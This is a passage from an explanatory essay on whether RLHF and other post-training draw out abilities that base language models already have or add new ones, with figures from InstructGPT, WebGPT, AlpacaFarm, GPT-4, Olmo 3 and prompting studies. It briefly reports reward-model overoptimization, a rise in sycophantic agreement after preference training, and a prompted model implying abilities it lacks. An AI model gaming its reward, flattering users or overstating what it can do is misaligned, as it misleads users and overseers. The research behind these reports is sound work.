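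In practice, PPO moves much further from the initial model, measured by KL divergence, than best-of-n does for the same improvement. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which repeated OpenAI's InstructGPT set-up with a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on the large reward model's preferences, optimised language models against the smaller ones, and checked the results with the large one. When they plotted the large reward model's scores against the small one's, PPO and best-of-n looked similar, though PPO reached a somewhat higher peak. They explain that a model can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds to the divergence without making answers better or worse. A large KL divergence is therefore poor evidence that a model has gained abilities.

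Comparisons with human judges are mixed. For *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to answer questions using a web browser. People preferred best-of-64 to the model trained only on demonstrations 68% of the time, compared with 58% for the reinforcement learning model. Combining the two methods was little better than best-of-64 alone. *WebGPT* suggests that the reward model may have suited best-of-n better, since much of its training data came from that method, and that reinforcement learning needs careful tuning.

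Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) found the opposite order in *AlpacaFarm*. They fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B and asked crowdworkers to compare its answers with those of text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model trained with PPO. The crowdworkers preferred the SFT model's answers 44% of the time, best-of-16 answers 51% and PPO answers 55%, each with a margin of about two points. Selection alone thus achieved about three fifths of PPO's gain. Drawing 1,024 samples did no better than drawing 16, presumably because the reward model was the limiting factor. Part of the gain also came from length, since the crowdworkers tended to prefer long answers. Best-of-16 answers were on average twice as long as the SFT model's, and PPO answers were longer too.

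These results fit the elicitation view well for ordinary requests. They are less informative about difficult tasks, where all 16 or 64 samples may be wrong and best-of-n has no correct answer to pick.

### How much the labels can carry

Another argument for elicitation starts from the small size of the human feedback, which for InstructGPT was about 33,000 rankings of four to nine answers each. Four answers have 4! = 24 possible orders, so a ranking carries at most log₂ 24, or 4.6 bits. Nine answers have 362,880 possible orders, or 18.5 bits. The whole set of rankings therefore carries at most 19 kilobytes if every prompt had four answers and 76 kilobytes if every prompt had nine. (Contractors could also mark ties, which allows more possible orders and raises the upper figure to about 94 kilobytes.)

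The amount of useful information must be smaller, because the contractors often disagreed and some of the bits reflect individual taste or mistakes. By comparison, GPT-3's weights take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes per weight.

A 76-kilobyte text file holds about 13,000 English words, too few for a decent French dictionary, so the rankings can't have taught InstructGPT a language or any large body of facts. But picking one behaviour out of a thousand takes only ten bits, so the rankings could easily indicate which of the model's existing behaviours people liked. This supports OpenAI's view that the procedure could teach little compared with pretraining, more directly than the compute figures do.

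However, OpenAI built the reward model from a pretrained GPT-3 model, so it can draw on what it learned about good and bad writing in pretraining as well as on the rankings. Most of the knowledge behind the scores used to train the language model may have come from pretraining too.

The demonstrations could carry more information. Going by the average lengths that Ouyang and colleagues report, the contractors' written answers for SFT came to roughly 550,000 tokens, or about 2 megabytes of text before compression. SFT can also train the model on answers that PPO would never have sampled. If a contractor writes an answer to which the model gives almost no probability, the loss is large and training pushes the model hard towards that answer. The demonstrations are therefore the first place to look for knowledge that post-training added to GPT-3.

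### From the optimum to a trained model

The formula for the optimum treats every prompt separately. A reward for a good answer to an English request would leave the probabilities of all answers to French requests unchanged. In a real network, the same weights produce every answer, so training on one prompt changes the response to others. InstructGPT's success with the French frog story depended on this spillover.

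The effects can also be harmful. Beirami and colleagues treat a small KL divergence as a sign that a model has largely kept the capabilities of its reference, but Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF lowered scores on the reading tests SQuAD and DROP. Mixing in pretraining text restored the scores, while a KL penalty 100 times the usual size did not fully restore them, at least in their smallest model. This is probably because the penalty applies only to the model's answers to its training prompts, so a model can stay close to its reference on those prompts and still change elsewhere.

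So we can't infer from the optimum what a trained model will do with a prompt or an answer that never came up in training. It might do better than before. For example, if PPO reinforced careful checking on easy questions, the habit could carry over to harder ones that no sampled answer had solved. The Bayesian reading neither predicts this nor rules it out. Korbak and colleagues call their account preliminary, and note that there may be no setting of a network's weights that produces the ideal posterior.

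The penalty may matter less than the formula suggests. Gao and colleagues found that it had much the same effect on the large reward model's scores as stopping training early, though they warn that this could depend on their settings. Ouyang and colleagues, who trained for a fixed number of episodes, got poor human ratings with β at 0 and at 2, and the best ratings at around 0.01 to 0.02. The two findings are compatible, since a run without a penalty would have needed to stop sooner. In either case, the trained model is somewhere on the way from the reference to the optimum, and its position depends on when the developer stopped.

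### Small gains over many steps

Even a modest change in probabilities can determine whether a model can do a long task. If a task has 50 independent steps and all of them must go right, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005). If training raises its reliability to 99% per step, it completes the task about 60% of the time.

The divergence per step is small:

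0.99 × ln(0.99/0.90) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.10) ≈ 0.07 nats

Over 50 steps this adds up to about 3.6 nats, more than the figure for best-of-16 but less than the figure for best-of-1,000. This is consistent with the formula. The reference model could already complete the task about once in 200 tries, so a tester who drew a thousand samples would call the improvement elicitation.

With 200 steps, the same training has a different result. The reference model would complete the task about once in 1.4 billion tries, and the trained model about 13% of the time. No realistic number of samples from the reference model would have revealed the ability, so for practical purposes training created it. Yet training only made the model more reliable at steps it already usually got right. A strong case that training elicits ability at single steps is therefore compatible with training creating the ability to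 complete whole tasks. Experiments are needed to show how much RLHF on short requests improves reliability per step. Real models can also sometimes notice and repair a mistake, which would make the reference model's success rate higher than this calculation suggests.

### Repeated rounds

The formula also assumes a fixed reference model, but developers can run RLHF more than once. Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can collect new comparisons on the current best model, fit a new reward model and train again, although most of their comparisons came from SFT models. If each round uses the previous round's model as its reference, the factors multiply. With a reward gap of 2β, a good answer with an initial probability of 1% would rise to 7%, 36%, 80% and 97% over four rounds.

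In theory, one round with a quarter of the penalty would do the same, but in practice repetition also changes which answers training can find. Suppose that one in 10,000 good answers contains an especially clever idea. At first, the model has a one-in-a-million chance of producing such an answer, so a run of 256,000 samples will probably contain none. Once good answers have risen from 1% to 92% of the total, a second run of the same size would contain about 23 clever ones, and people could start to reward them. In this way, each round extends what Li and Liu call accessible support.

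New labels also keep the reward model accurate for the kinds of answers the language model now gives. Gao and colleagues estimate, by extrapolating from their single-round results, that splitting the same total movement into k rounds adds a gain proportional to the logarithm of k. They did not test this, and expect it to fail when the rounds become too small.

### Few bits and great skill

The information estimate limits what facts the feedback could have taught, but it doesn't limit skill in the same way. At one bit each, the 900 comparisons used to teach a simulated robot to backflip come to a little over 100 bytes. The comparisons only indicated what people wanted, and the robot learned how to do it through many attempts in the simulator.

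Self-play in games is a more dramatic case. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started from random play, with only the rules of Go, and improved by playing against itself until it was stronger than any human player. The result of a game is a single bit, which a computer can work out from the rules. In the sense that matters for the estimate, nearly everything AlphaGo Zero needed was in a rulebook of a few pages. Its skill came from computing what followed from those rules.

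The 76 kilobytes of rankings therefore don't rule out that InstructGPT gained a new skill. But RLHF lacks two things that made self-play work. AlphaGo Zero played millions of games and searched through possible moves before choosing each one, whereas InstructGPT's training sampled about eight answers to each prompt. The rules of Go also determine the winner correctly however strong the players become, while a reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those that people ranked. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, training kept raising the small reward model's scores, but the large reward model's scores rose at first and then fell, so training past that peak made the language model worse at the task.

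## What comparisons before and after RLHF showed

The most direct evidence of what RLHF did comes from testing models before and after it. OpenAI ran an influential comparison before InstructGPT, on the single task of summarising Reddit posts. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned models built like GPT-3 on posts that included the poster's own short summary. They then trained the models further with RLHF, using about 65,000 human comparisons of summaries.

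Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time. They preferred the summaries of a model ten times as large, which had received only supervised fine-tuning, 43% of the time. A 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model did better than the small one. Its summaries tended to be longer, but even after an adjustment for length, labellers preferred them to the human ones about 65% of the time.

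RLHF produced a model whose summaries beat the human-written examples it had started from. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce all the examples, including hasty ones, while comparisons push it towards the better ones. *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a write-up on GreaterWrong, a mirror of the forum LessWrong, points out that the human summaries varied in quality, so beating them doesn't make a model superhuman.

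One of the posts came from a 20-year-old man who wanted advice before his first date, a bicycle trip to the beach the next day. The supervised model's summary mentioned the girl and the beach but not that this was his first date. The RLHF model's summary included that, and also that the date was the next day, that it involved cycling, and that he was nervous and wanted tips. In labellers' ratings too, RLHF helped most with coverage, which is how much of the important information a summary includes, though it also improved accuracy and coherence. A model that can already write a fluent summary can probably add one more detail, so the improvement looks more like learning what readers want than learning to summarise.

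The improvement also carried over to news articles. According to OpenAI's post *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the models had seen news in pretraining, but all the human feedback concerned Reddit posts. After an adjustment for length, labellers still rated the 6.7-billion-parameter model's news summaries above the human-written ones. The human-written summaries were a weak baseline, however, since Stiennon and colleagues found that labellers also preferred an article's first three sentences to its human-written summary.

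### From GPT-3 to InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to the wide range of requests OpenAI's customers sent. They tested the models on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training, and had their contractors judge the answers.

Ouyang and colleagues compared GPT-3 on its own, GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt before each request, the SFT model, and the models trained with PPO. Labellers' ratings rose at each step. Mixing pretraining text into the PPO stage made little difference to the ratings. They also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public language tasks with instructions.

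| Model compared with the largest InstructGPT | How often labellers preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% (± 3) |
| GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt | 71% (± 4) |
| SFT model | 73% (± 2) |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 78% (± 4) |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 79% (± 4) |

In the Bradley–Terry model, a preference of 85% corresponds to a gap of about 1.7 points and one of 71% to about 0.9. By this measure, a single prompt closed roughly half the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT without changing any weights. This is a rough estimate, because preferences don't always fit on one scale. The SFT model and the prompted GPT-3 look equally good in these head-to-head figures, although the SFT model did better in the main evaluation.

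To find the prompt, two of the researchers each spent an hour with GPT-3 looking for their two best prefixes, and the team kept the one the reward model scored highest. It then placed this prefix in front of every request, whether for a story or for a summary. The 71% therefore measures InstructGPT's advantage over GPT-3 when little effort went into the prompt. Later prompting methods, or a prompt written for each task, might have reduced that advantage further.

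The results for FLAN and T0 are also evidence about how much the models had to learn. OpenAI trained models on about a million examples from each collection, and they were about as good as the prompted GPT-3 and worse than the SFT model, which had seen about 13,000 demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues explain that public collections favour tasks that are easy to score, such as classification and question answering. These made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Training on the right kind of request mattered more for winning labellers' approval than the number of examples.

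### What a win rate mixes together

A labeller may prefer an answer because it attempts the task, gets the facts right, obeys a length limit or has a better tone, and a win rate combines all of these. OpenAI also asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, although they had put helpfulness first when labelling the training data.

Willingness alone could produce a win rate as high as 85%. Suppose that InstructGPT attempts every request and GPT-3 attempts 30%, and that the two are equally good when they try. If labellers always prefer an attempt to a non-attempt and otherwise choose at random, InstructGPT wins all of the 70% of cases in which GPT-3 doesn't try and half of the rest:

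0.70 + 0.30 / 2 = 0.85

A prompt that raised GPT-3's attempts to 58% would cut the win rate to 71%. The actual differences surely varied more than this, but the win rates alone can't show that InstructGPT was better at any task.

One of Ouyang and colleagues' examples fits this account well. They gave GPT-3 and InstructGPT a short program and asked what one of its lists was for. GPT-3 replied with four multiple-choice options, as if the question came from an exam, while InstructGPT gave an explanation that was not quite correct. But GPT-3 did answer the question about half the time, so ten samples would almost certainly have included at least one answer.

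Labellers also found that InstructGPT made up facts 21% of the time and GPT-3 41% on tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, such as summarising a passage. This is closer to a difference in reliability, though some of GPT-3's fabrications may have come from failing to follow the task.

Labellers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Someone who thinks RLHF added capability can say that it gave the small model something GPT-3 lacked despite being more than 100 times as large. Even for the largest model, the extra training took less than 2% of the compute used for pretraining.

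On the elicitation view, the same result is evidence that labellers were not measuring ability. Scores on standard tests support this reading. The small InstructGPT answered the question, but it knew less and could do less than the large GPT-3. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the sensible continuation of an everyday scene, they scored 55% and 78% respectively without examples in the prompt. On translation from French to English, they scored 25.8 and 38.9 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with a human translation.

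### Were the prompts fair to GPT-3?

Customers had written the prompts in the main test for earlier versions of InstructGPT. Such prompts state a request plainly, and base models handle plain requests badly. Ouyang and colleagues recognised that this probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so they repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3 itself. Those customers had reason to write prompts that worked for a base model.

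InstructGPT's advantage over GPT-3 hardly changed on prompts that ordinary users had adapted to GPT-3, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse. So the advantage did not come only from awkwardly worded requests. This doesn't tell us how GPT-3 would have done with prompts written by an expert.

The labellers who judged the answers had also supplied the training data, so OpenAI checked whether InstructGPT had simply learned their tastes. It hired a second group who had produced no training data, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. Both groups still had to guess what a customer had wanted from the prompt alone.

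### The alignment tax

InstructGPT's scores on many standard tests fell after RLHF. They should have risen if RLHF had made the model more able in general. Ouyang and colleagues call the drop an "alignment tax", meaning performance lost on some tasks when a model is trained to behave as people want. It worried them because it gives users a reason to prefer the less aligned model.

The table gives scores for the largest models on translation and on two reading tests, SQuAD and DROP. Some DROP questions require arithmetic. InstructGPT's last training stage included pretraining text, and "PPO alone" is the version trained without it.

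| Test | Examples in prompt | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO alone | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | none | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuAD | a few | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | none | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP | a few | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | none | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English | a few | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

PPO alone lowered scores the most, particularly on translation, and mixing in pretraining text recovered about two thirds or more of that loss. OpenAI used eight pretraining examples for every answer the model wrote in training. The loss also grew during training. In a test on the smallest model, with pretraining text included, scores on SQuAD and DROP started above GPT-3's and fell slightly below them.

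Some of the loss is probably due to answer format. The two reading tests, DROP and SQuAD, score answers by their overlap with a short reference answer. If the reference is "25 to 44", a full sentence containing those words gets less than half marks. Examples in the prompt show the model that a short answer is wanted. Without examples, InstructGPT scored 12 points lower than GPT-3 on DROP, but with a few it scored only two points lower. Format can't explain all of PPO's effect, since PPO alone still lowered scores by 13 points on translation and 18 on SQuAD with examples in the prompt.

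*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, found that the alignment tax depends on model size. Small models did worse on a wide range of tests after RLHF. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than before when the prompt contained no examples, and about the same when it contained a few. The elicitation view would predict this result for models with enough ability to draw on. On that view, RLHF did what examples would otherwise have done, so it gave no further advantage over the base model when both had examples.

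### GPT-4's exams

OpenAI published a cleaner test of the same question a year after InstructGPT. An appendix to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4 before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams, from university admission tests to a sommelier qualification. The average score was 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's ability on exams came mainly from pretraining.

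Each prompt included worked problems with explanations and answers, so that even a base model, which only predicts text, would continue in the right form. The model then wrote its own explanation before choosing a lettered answer. Any advantage RLHF gave in understanding the task would therefore have mattered little, and the comparison mostly measured knowledge and reasoning.

After RLHF, scores rose on 13 individual exams and fell on 15. The score on the quantitative part of the GRE, a test for admission to graduate school, rose from 57.5% to 67.5%, a difference of only four questions. The SAT maths score fell from 91.4% to 86.2%, a difference of three questions.

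To see how much chance could explain, suppose that two equally able models each get any question right with probability p. On a test with n questions, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of

√(2 × p × (1 − p) / n)

If two equally able models each have a 65% chance of answering any question correctly, the standard error of the difference between their scores on a 60-question test is about 8.7 percentage points. Their scores would therefore often differ by five questions.

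| Exam | Questions | Before RLHF | After RLHF | Change, in questions | Standard deviation by chance, in questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRE quantitative | 40 | 57.5% | 67.5% | +4 | 4.3 |
| SAT maths | 58 | 91.4% | 86.2% | −3 | 3.4 |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 58.3% | 71.7% | +8 | 5.2 |
| US chemistry olympiad, local round | 60 | 51.7% | 63.3% | +7 | 5.4 |
| Medical self-assessment | 1,080 | 77.9% | 74.7% | about −35 | 20 |

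In 28 exams, chance alone would produce three or four changes larger than one and a half standard deviations. Only two were that large, the rise in AP Chemistry and the fall in the medical test. The calculation probably overstates the noise, because a model always gets some questions right and others wrong, so a few of the changes may be real. But the scores are consistent with no real gain or loss in any subject.

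By the same calculation, the average over all the exams has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. The comparison rules out a large change in GPT-4's exam ability from RLHF, at least on multiple-choice questions, but not a rise or fall of two or three points.

OpenAI did not publish a similar comparison for questions that require a written answer, explaining that its way of collecting those answers probably favours a model that follows instructions. The multiple-choice comparison therefore leaves out much of what people use an assistant for. It would hardly show the small gains in reliability that matter over the many steps of writing an essay, a long proof or a working program. OpenAI also did not disclose GPT-4's training method in the report, so "after RLHF" may include supervised fine-tuning.

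Scores did change a great deal on one standard test, TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. GPT-4's base version did only slightly better on it than GPT-3.5, while the version after RLHF did much better. (OpenAI did not check whether questions from the test were in the RLHF data.) In Ouyang and colleagues' results, the gain came from reinforcement learning and not from the demonstrations: the largest GPT-3 gave true and informative answers 25% of the time, the SFT model 27%, the model with PPO alone 75% and InstructGPT 69%.

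A base model predicts what people write, and people write that you can't teach an old dog new tricks. After RLHF, GPT-4 chose the answer that you can. RLHF probably made the model choose the true answer over the familiar saying, rather than teaching it a new fact about dogs. Yet when Ouyang and colleagues tried three prompts on GPT-3, at most about a quarter of its answers were both true and informative, even with a prompt that asked for care and warned against common myths. For a user with only those prompts, RLHF supplied something that GPT-3 lacked.

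### Less doubt and less variety

RLHF also made GPT-4's probabilities less reliable. OpenAI tested the model on part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The base model was well calibrated, meaning that, for example, about 80% of the answers to which it gave a probability of 80% were right. After post-training, the model was much less well calibrated.

RLHF can make a model's probabilities less accurate without changing its exam scores. Suppose that a base model gives one answer a probability of 60% and another 40%, and that the reward model scores the first answer 0.05 points higher. With InstructGPT's penalty coefficient of 0.02, the optimum multiplies the odds of the first answer by e^2.5, or about 12, which raises its probability to about 95%. The model still picks the same answer and is right just as often, but its probability no longer matches its accuracy. Unlike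 next-token prediction, training on preferences between answers doesn't reward accurate probabilities.

The same sharpening makes a model's answers more alike. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning on summarising and following instructions. The RLHF models did better on inputs unlike their training data, and their advantage tended to grow as the inputs became less familiar. But their outputs were much less varied than the supervised models' outputs.

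The better generalisation fits with Stiennon and colleagues' news summaries and InstructGPT's French story, and it's some evidence that RLHF teaches more than a set of approved answers. The loss of variety matters for any test that allows many samples. If a model gives nearly the same answer every time, a hundred tries are little better than one, so a base model that succeeds less often per try may solve more problems given enough tries.

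### A recent model, stage by stage

These results are for models from 2020 to 2023. Developers now use more stages of post-training and far more data, so the pattern might have changed. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports scores after each stage for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI.

Olmo 3 comes in a Think version, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, and an Instruct version, which answers directly. Both go through supervised fine-tuning, then preference training with DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks answers to math or coding problems. Olmo's final stage also includes chat prompts, with another language model judging the responses. The scores below are for the 7-billion-parameter models.

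| Test | Think: SFT | Think: DPO | Think: final | Instruct: SFT | Instruct: DPO | Instruct: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 74.9 | 74.8 | 77.8 | 67.1 | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| PopQA (facts) | 20.8 | 24.7 | 23.7 | 16.5 | 20.7 | 14.1 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 | 7.2 | 20.4 | 32.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 | 20.0 | 18.8 | 29.5 |
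| IFEval (precise instructions) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (preference) | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |

The old pattern broadly holds for knowledge. Preference training doubled the Instruct model's win rate on AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges answers to ordinary requests, but raised its MMLU score by only two points. The Think model's MMLU score did not change at that stage. Both models gained about four points on PopQA, but the Instruct model lost that gain in the final stage.

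The Instruct model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students, nearly tripled with preference training, from 7.2 to 20.4, a gain of a kind that GPT-4's exams did not show. Much of that gain may have been old ability recovered rather than new ability added. Ettinger and colleagues built the Instruct model from the Think model's SFT version, which had scored 57.6 on the same test, and training it to answer briefly had brought the score down to 7.2. They also note that AIME scores rise with answer length, and that preference training tends to lengthen answers unless developers prevent it.

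The Think model is a better test because it could reason at length from the start. In a separate comparison on ten tests, its average was 70.1 after SFT. Preference training and reinforcement learning each improved on this modestly. The average rose to 72.7 with preference training alone, 71.9 with reinforcement learning alone, and 74.1 with both.

Ettinger and colleagues argue that preference training with DPO widened the range of problems the Think model could solve, as well as making it reliable. On AIME problems, the model's pass@k was higher after DPO than before it, even with k at 32.

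With a budget of 32 samples, that counts as creating capability, but the budget is small. If training raised the success rate on a problem from one in a thousand to one in twenty, the chance of solving it within 32 tries would rise from 3% to 81%. A tester who drew several thousand samples before training would already have found a solution. The comparison was also with the SFT model, not the base model.

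Olmo's preference training also differs from RLHF in that most of its data involved no human judgement. For the Think model, the developers paired an answer from Qwen3 32B, a capable model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B, and labelled the larger model's answer as better. Such pairs could pass on something about how a stronger model reasons, but simple copying doesn't explain the gain. When Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned an SFT version of the 7-billion-parameter model on the larger model's answers alone, its average score fell from 70.3 to 64.5, while training on the contrast between good and bad answers raised it to 72.9.

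Preference training also had a different starting point with Olmo 3 than with GPT-3. Olmo 3's developers deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into the last part of pretraining. They then fine-tuned the Think model on far more supervised examples than InstructGPT used, about 2.3 million, and many contained reasoning written by stronger models. These earlier stages had already taught the model much of what RLHF once had to bring out.

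Preference training can also make a model less dependable. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement, or going along with the user, more than doubled at the DPO stage and stayed high through reinforcement learning. A sycophantic model may agree with a mistaken user on a question it could otherwise answer correctly, so on a test that includes the user's opinion, a change in manner could look like a loss of ability.

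### What the model represents and what it answers

Researchers can also look inside a model to see whether post-training changed its internal representations or only its answers. Laubrock (2026) did this in *Represented but misread* for six open base models and their post-trained versions. He used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a network's internal activity, and compared their predictions with the models' answers.

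One task was to judge whether statements, some of them containing "not", were true. The probes could distinguish true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, before and after post-training. Several base models still answered badly, and post-training corrected them. This is elicitation in an unusually literal sense, since the base model already had the information and post-training brought it into the answer. But a probe can find information that the network can't use, so the probes' success doesn't prove that a better prompt would have corrected the base models' answers.

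Post-training could also make answers worse. When models were asked whether a person or an AI had written a German text, their answers distinguished the two less well on average after post-training, although probes still distinguished them well. Laubrock had checkpoints from each stage of training for two of the model families, and in those the change happened during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. The change also depended on early layers of the network, so it was more than a final adjustment of style.

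He then added 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of news texts to the fine-tuning data and left the rest as it was. The model's answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but on chat messages it now tended to call human messages AI and AI messages human. A probe trained on the base model's representations of news texts had made the same mistake. The examples had taught the model to use a distinction it already represented, even on texts where that distinction gave the wrong answer.

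## How far prompting takes a base model

Prompting tests the elicitation view more directly than comparisons of trained models do, because it doesn't change the weights. If a base model does as well as its tuned version when the same prompt precedes every request, it must already have had the ability, apart from anything the prompt supplied. The prompt has to stay fixed because someone who rewrites it for each question can slip in part of the answer, whereas a page of text can't hold the answers to a thousand unrelated questions. OpenAI's prompted GPT-3 closed about half the gap to InstructGPT with only two hours' work on the prompt, and other researchers have put more effort into their prompts.

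### A long dialogue prompt

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) got base models of up to 52 billion parameters to behave as assistants by placing a prompt before each request. The prompt, written by two Anthropic researchers, contained 14 fictional conversations between a person and a polite, helpful and accurate AI assistant, about 4,600 words in all. Askell and colleagues left unprompted models out of their tests with people because those models would probably have strayed from the dialogue format or failed to stop at the end of a reply.

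None of the 14 conversations in the prompt showed the assistant refusing a harmful request, yet the prompted models often avoided harmful behaviour. The prompt seems to have indicated what sort of character was speaking, leaving the models to draw on pretraining for how that character would behave. It also did little damage to the larger models' other abilities. On programming problems, it lowered the scores of small models but raised those of the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters.

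A long prompt takes up space in the model's input and costs compute on every request. Askell and colleagues therefore introduced context distillation, which trains a copy of the model to behave without the prompt as the original does with it. The training minimises

L(θ) = KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X))

Here C is the prompt, X is text from a large corpus, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the copy. The original is given the prompt followed by the text, while the copy is given only the text. Training moves the copy's probabilities towards the original's. Fine-tuning on the prompt itself would have a different effect. A model prompted with the numbers from 1 to 63 predicts 64 next, but a model fine-tuned on that list doesn't start its next text with 64, though it will continue the count if a text starts one.

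The distilled copy was trained only to imitate the base model with a 4,600-word prompt in front of it. Because the copy has new weights and needs no prompt, it looks to a user like a model that has learned to be an assistant. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) points out that the prompted original is the theoretical upper limit for the copy. In practice the copy came close, as contractors preferred the prompted model only about 53% of the time. Training that greatly changes a model's behaviour may therefore add almost nothing to what the model could already do.

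Askell and colleagues did not compare their prompted models with an RLHF model. They expected prompting to have limits, since a prompt may only get a model to imitate some mixture of what it has read. Such a model might imply that it can book a flight, because a helpful person would, even though an honest assistant would admit that it can't.

### "Let's think step by step"

A short prompt had a large effect on arithmetic. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) added "Let's think step by step" after a question and let the model write out its reasoning. They then gave the model the question and its reasoning and asked for the final answer. On MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems, the accuracy of text-davinci-002 rose from 17.7% to 78.7%.

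OpenAI had already fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on demonstrations, although people often cite that result as evidence of hidden ability in base models. Kojima and colleagues also tested the original GPT-3 and an earlier tuned model, text-davinci-001. The table gives accuracy on MultiArith in per cent. Plain examples contain only questions and answers, while worked examples also show the reasoning.

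| Model | Question alone | "Step by step" | Eight plain examples | Eight worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (base) | 3.3 | 19.0 | 8.1 | 44.3 |
| text-davinci-001 | 8.0 | 47.8 | 14.0 | 36.8 |
| text-davinci-002 | 17.7 | 78.7 | 33.7 | 93.0 |

GPT-3 gained far less than either tuned model with the phrase alone, but it did better than text-davinci-001 with worked examples. A tester who used only the phrase would have concluded that tuning had more than doubled the model's arithmetic ability, while one who used worked examples would have found no gain. The much higher scores of text-davinci-002 are harder to interpret because OpenAI trained it on data up to June 2021, compared with October 2019 for text-davinci-001.

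PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter base model, is better evidence that the phrase can work without tuning. The phrase raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 12.5% to 43.0%, about as much as it raised text-davinci-002's. When Kojima and colleagues sampled 40 solutions to each problem and took the most common answer, PaLM reached 70.1%.

### Three examples and a count of tokens

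Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, examined where a tuned model's token choices differ from its base model's. They had the tuned model answer a request, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same request and the answer so far, then checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's token.

Across 1,000 requests, the base model ranked the tuned model's chosen token first at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The exceptions were mostly stylistic words, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry", and safety warnings. Words that stated the facts of an answer usually ranked first in both models. The two models differed most near the start of an answer and less as it went on. Lin and colleagues found similar patterns in three pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters, one tuned with RLHF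 and two with supervised fine-tuning only.

This agreement is good evidence that the base model can continue an assistant's answer, but weaker evidence that it could have produced one, because at every position it was given the tuned model's preceding text. In an answer of 300 tokens, about 23 would fall outside the base model's top three. A token ranked fourth or lower has a probability of at most 25%, so the chance that the base model would sample all 23 is at most 0.25²³, or about one in 70 trillion. Many other answers would be just as good, but two models that agree on most tokens aren't necessarily equally likely to produce a given answer.

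Lin and colleagues therefore also tested whether a base model could write good answers from the start. They wrote a 1,011-token prompt called URIAL, with general instructions and three example answers. Each example responds warmly to the question, gives details, often in a numbered list, and ends with a short summary. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the models' answers to 1,000 requests on a scale of 1 to 5 for qualities such as helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

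| Model | Base with a plain template | Base with URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

With three examples, then, Llama 2 7B came most of the way to matching its RLHF version, and the other two base models outperformed their tuned versions. Tuning had also made at least one fact harder to elicit. Mistral 7B with URIAL answered that Facebook had changed its name to Meta, whereas the tuned version answered that it had not.

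The grades depended heavily on style. With ordinary examples in a plain style, Llama 2 7B averaged only 3.18. People agreed with the AI grader's preferences about 88% of the time, so the grades probably reflect what users like, but they're a poor measure of difficult skills. Lin and colleagues found the open models weak at mathematics and coding, with or without tuning, and wrote that developers may still need tuning for those tasks and for agents that act over many steps.

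### Where examples fall short

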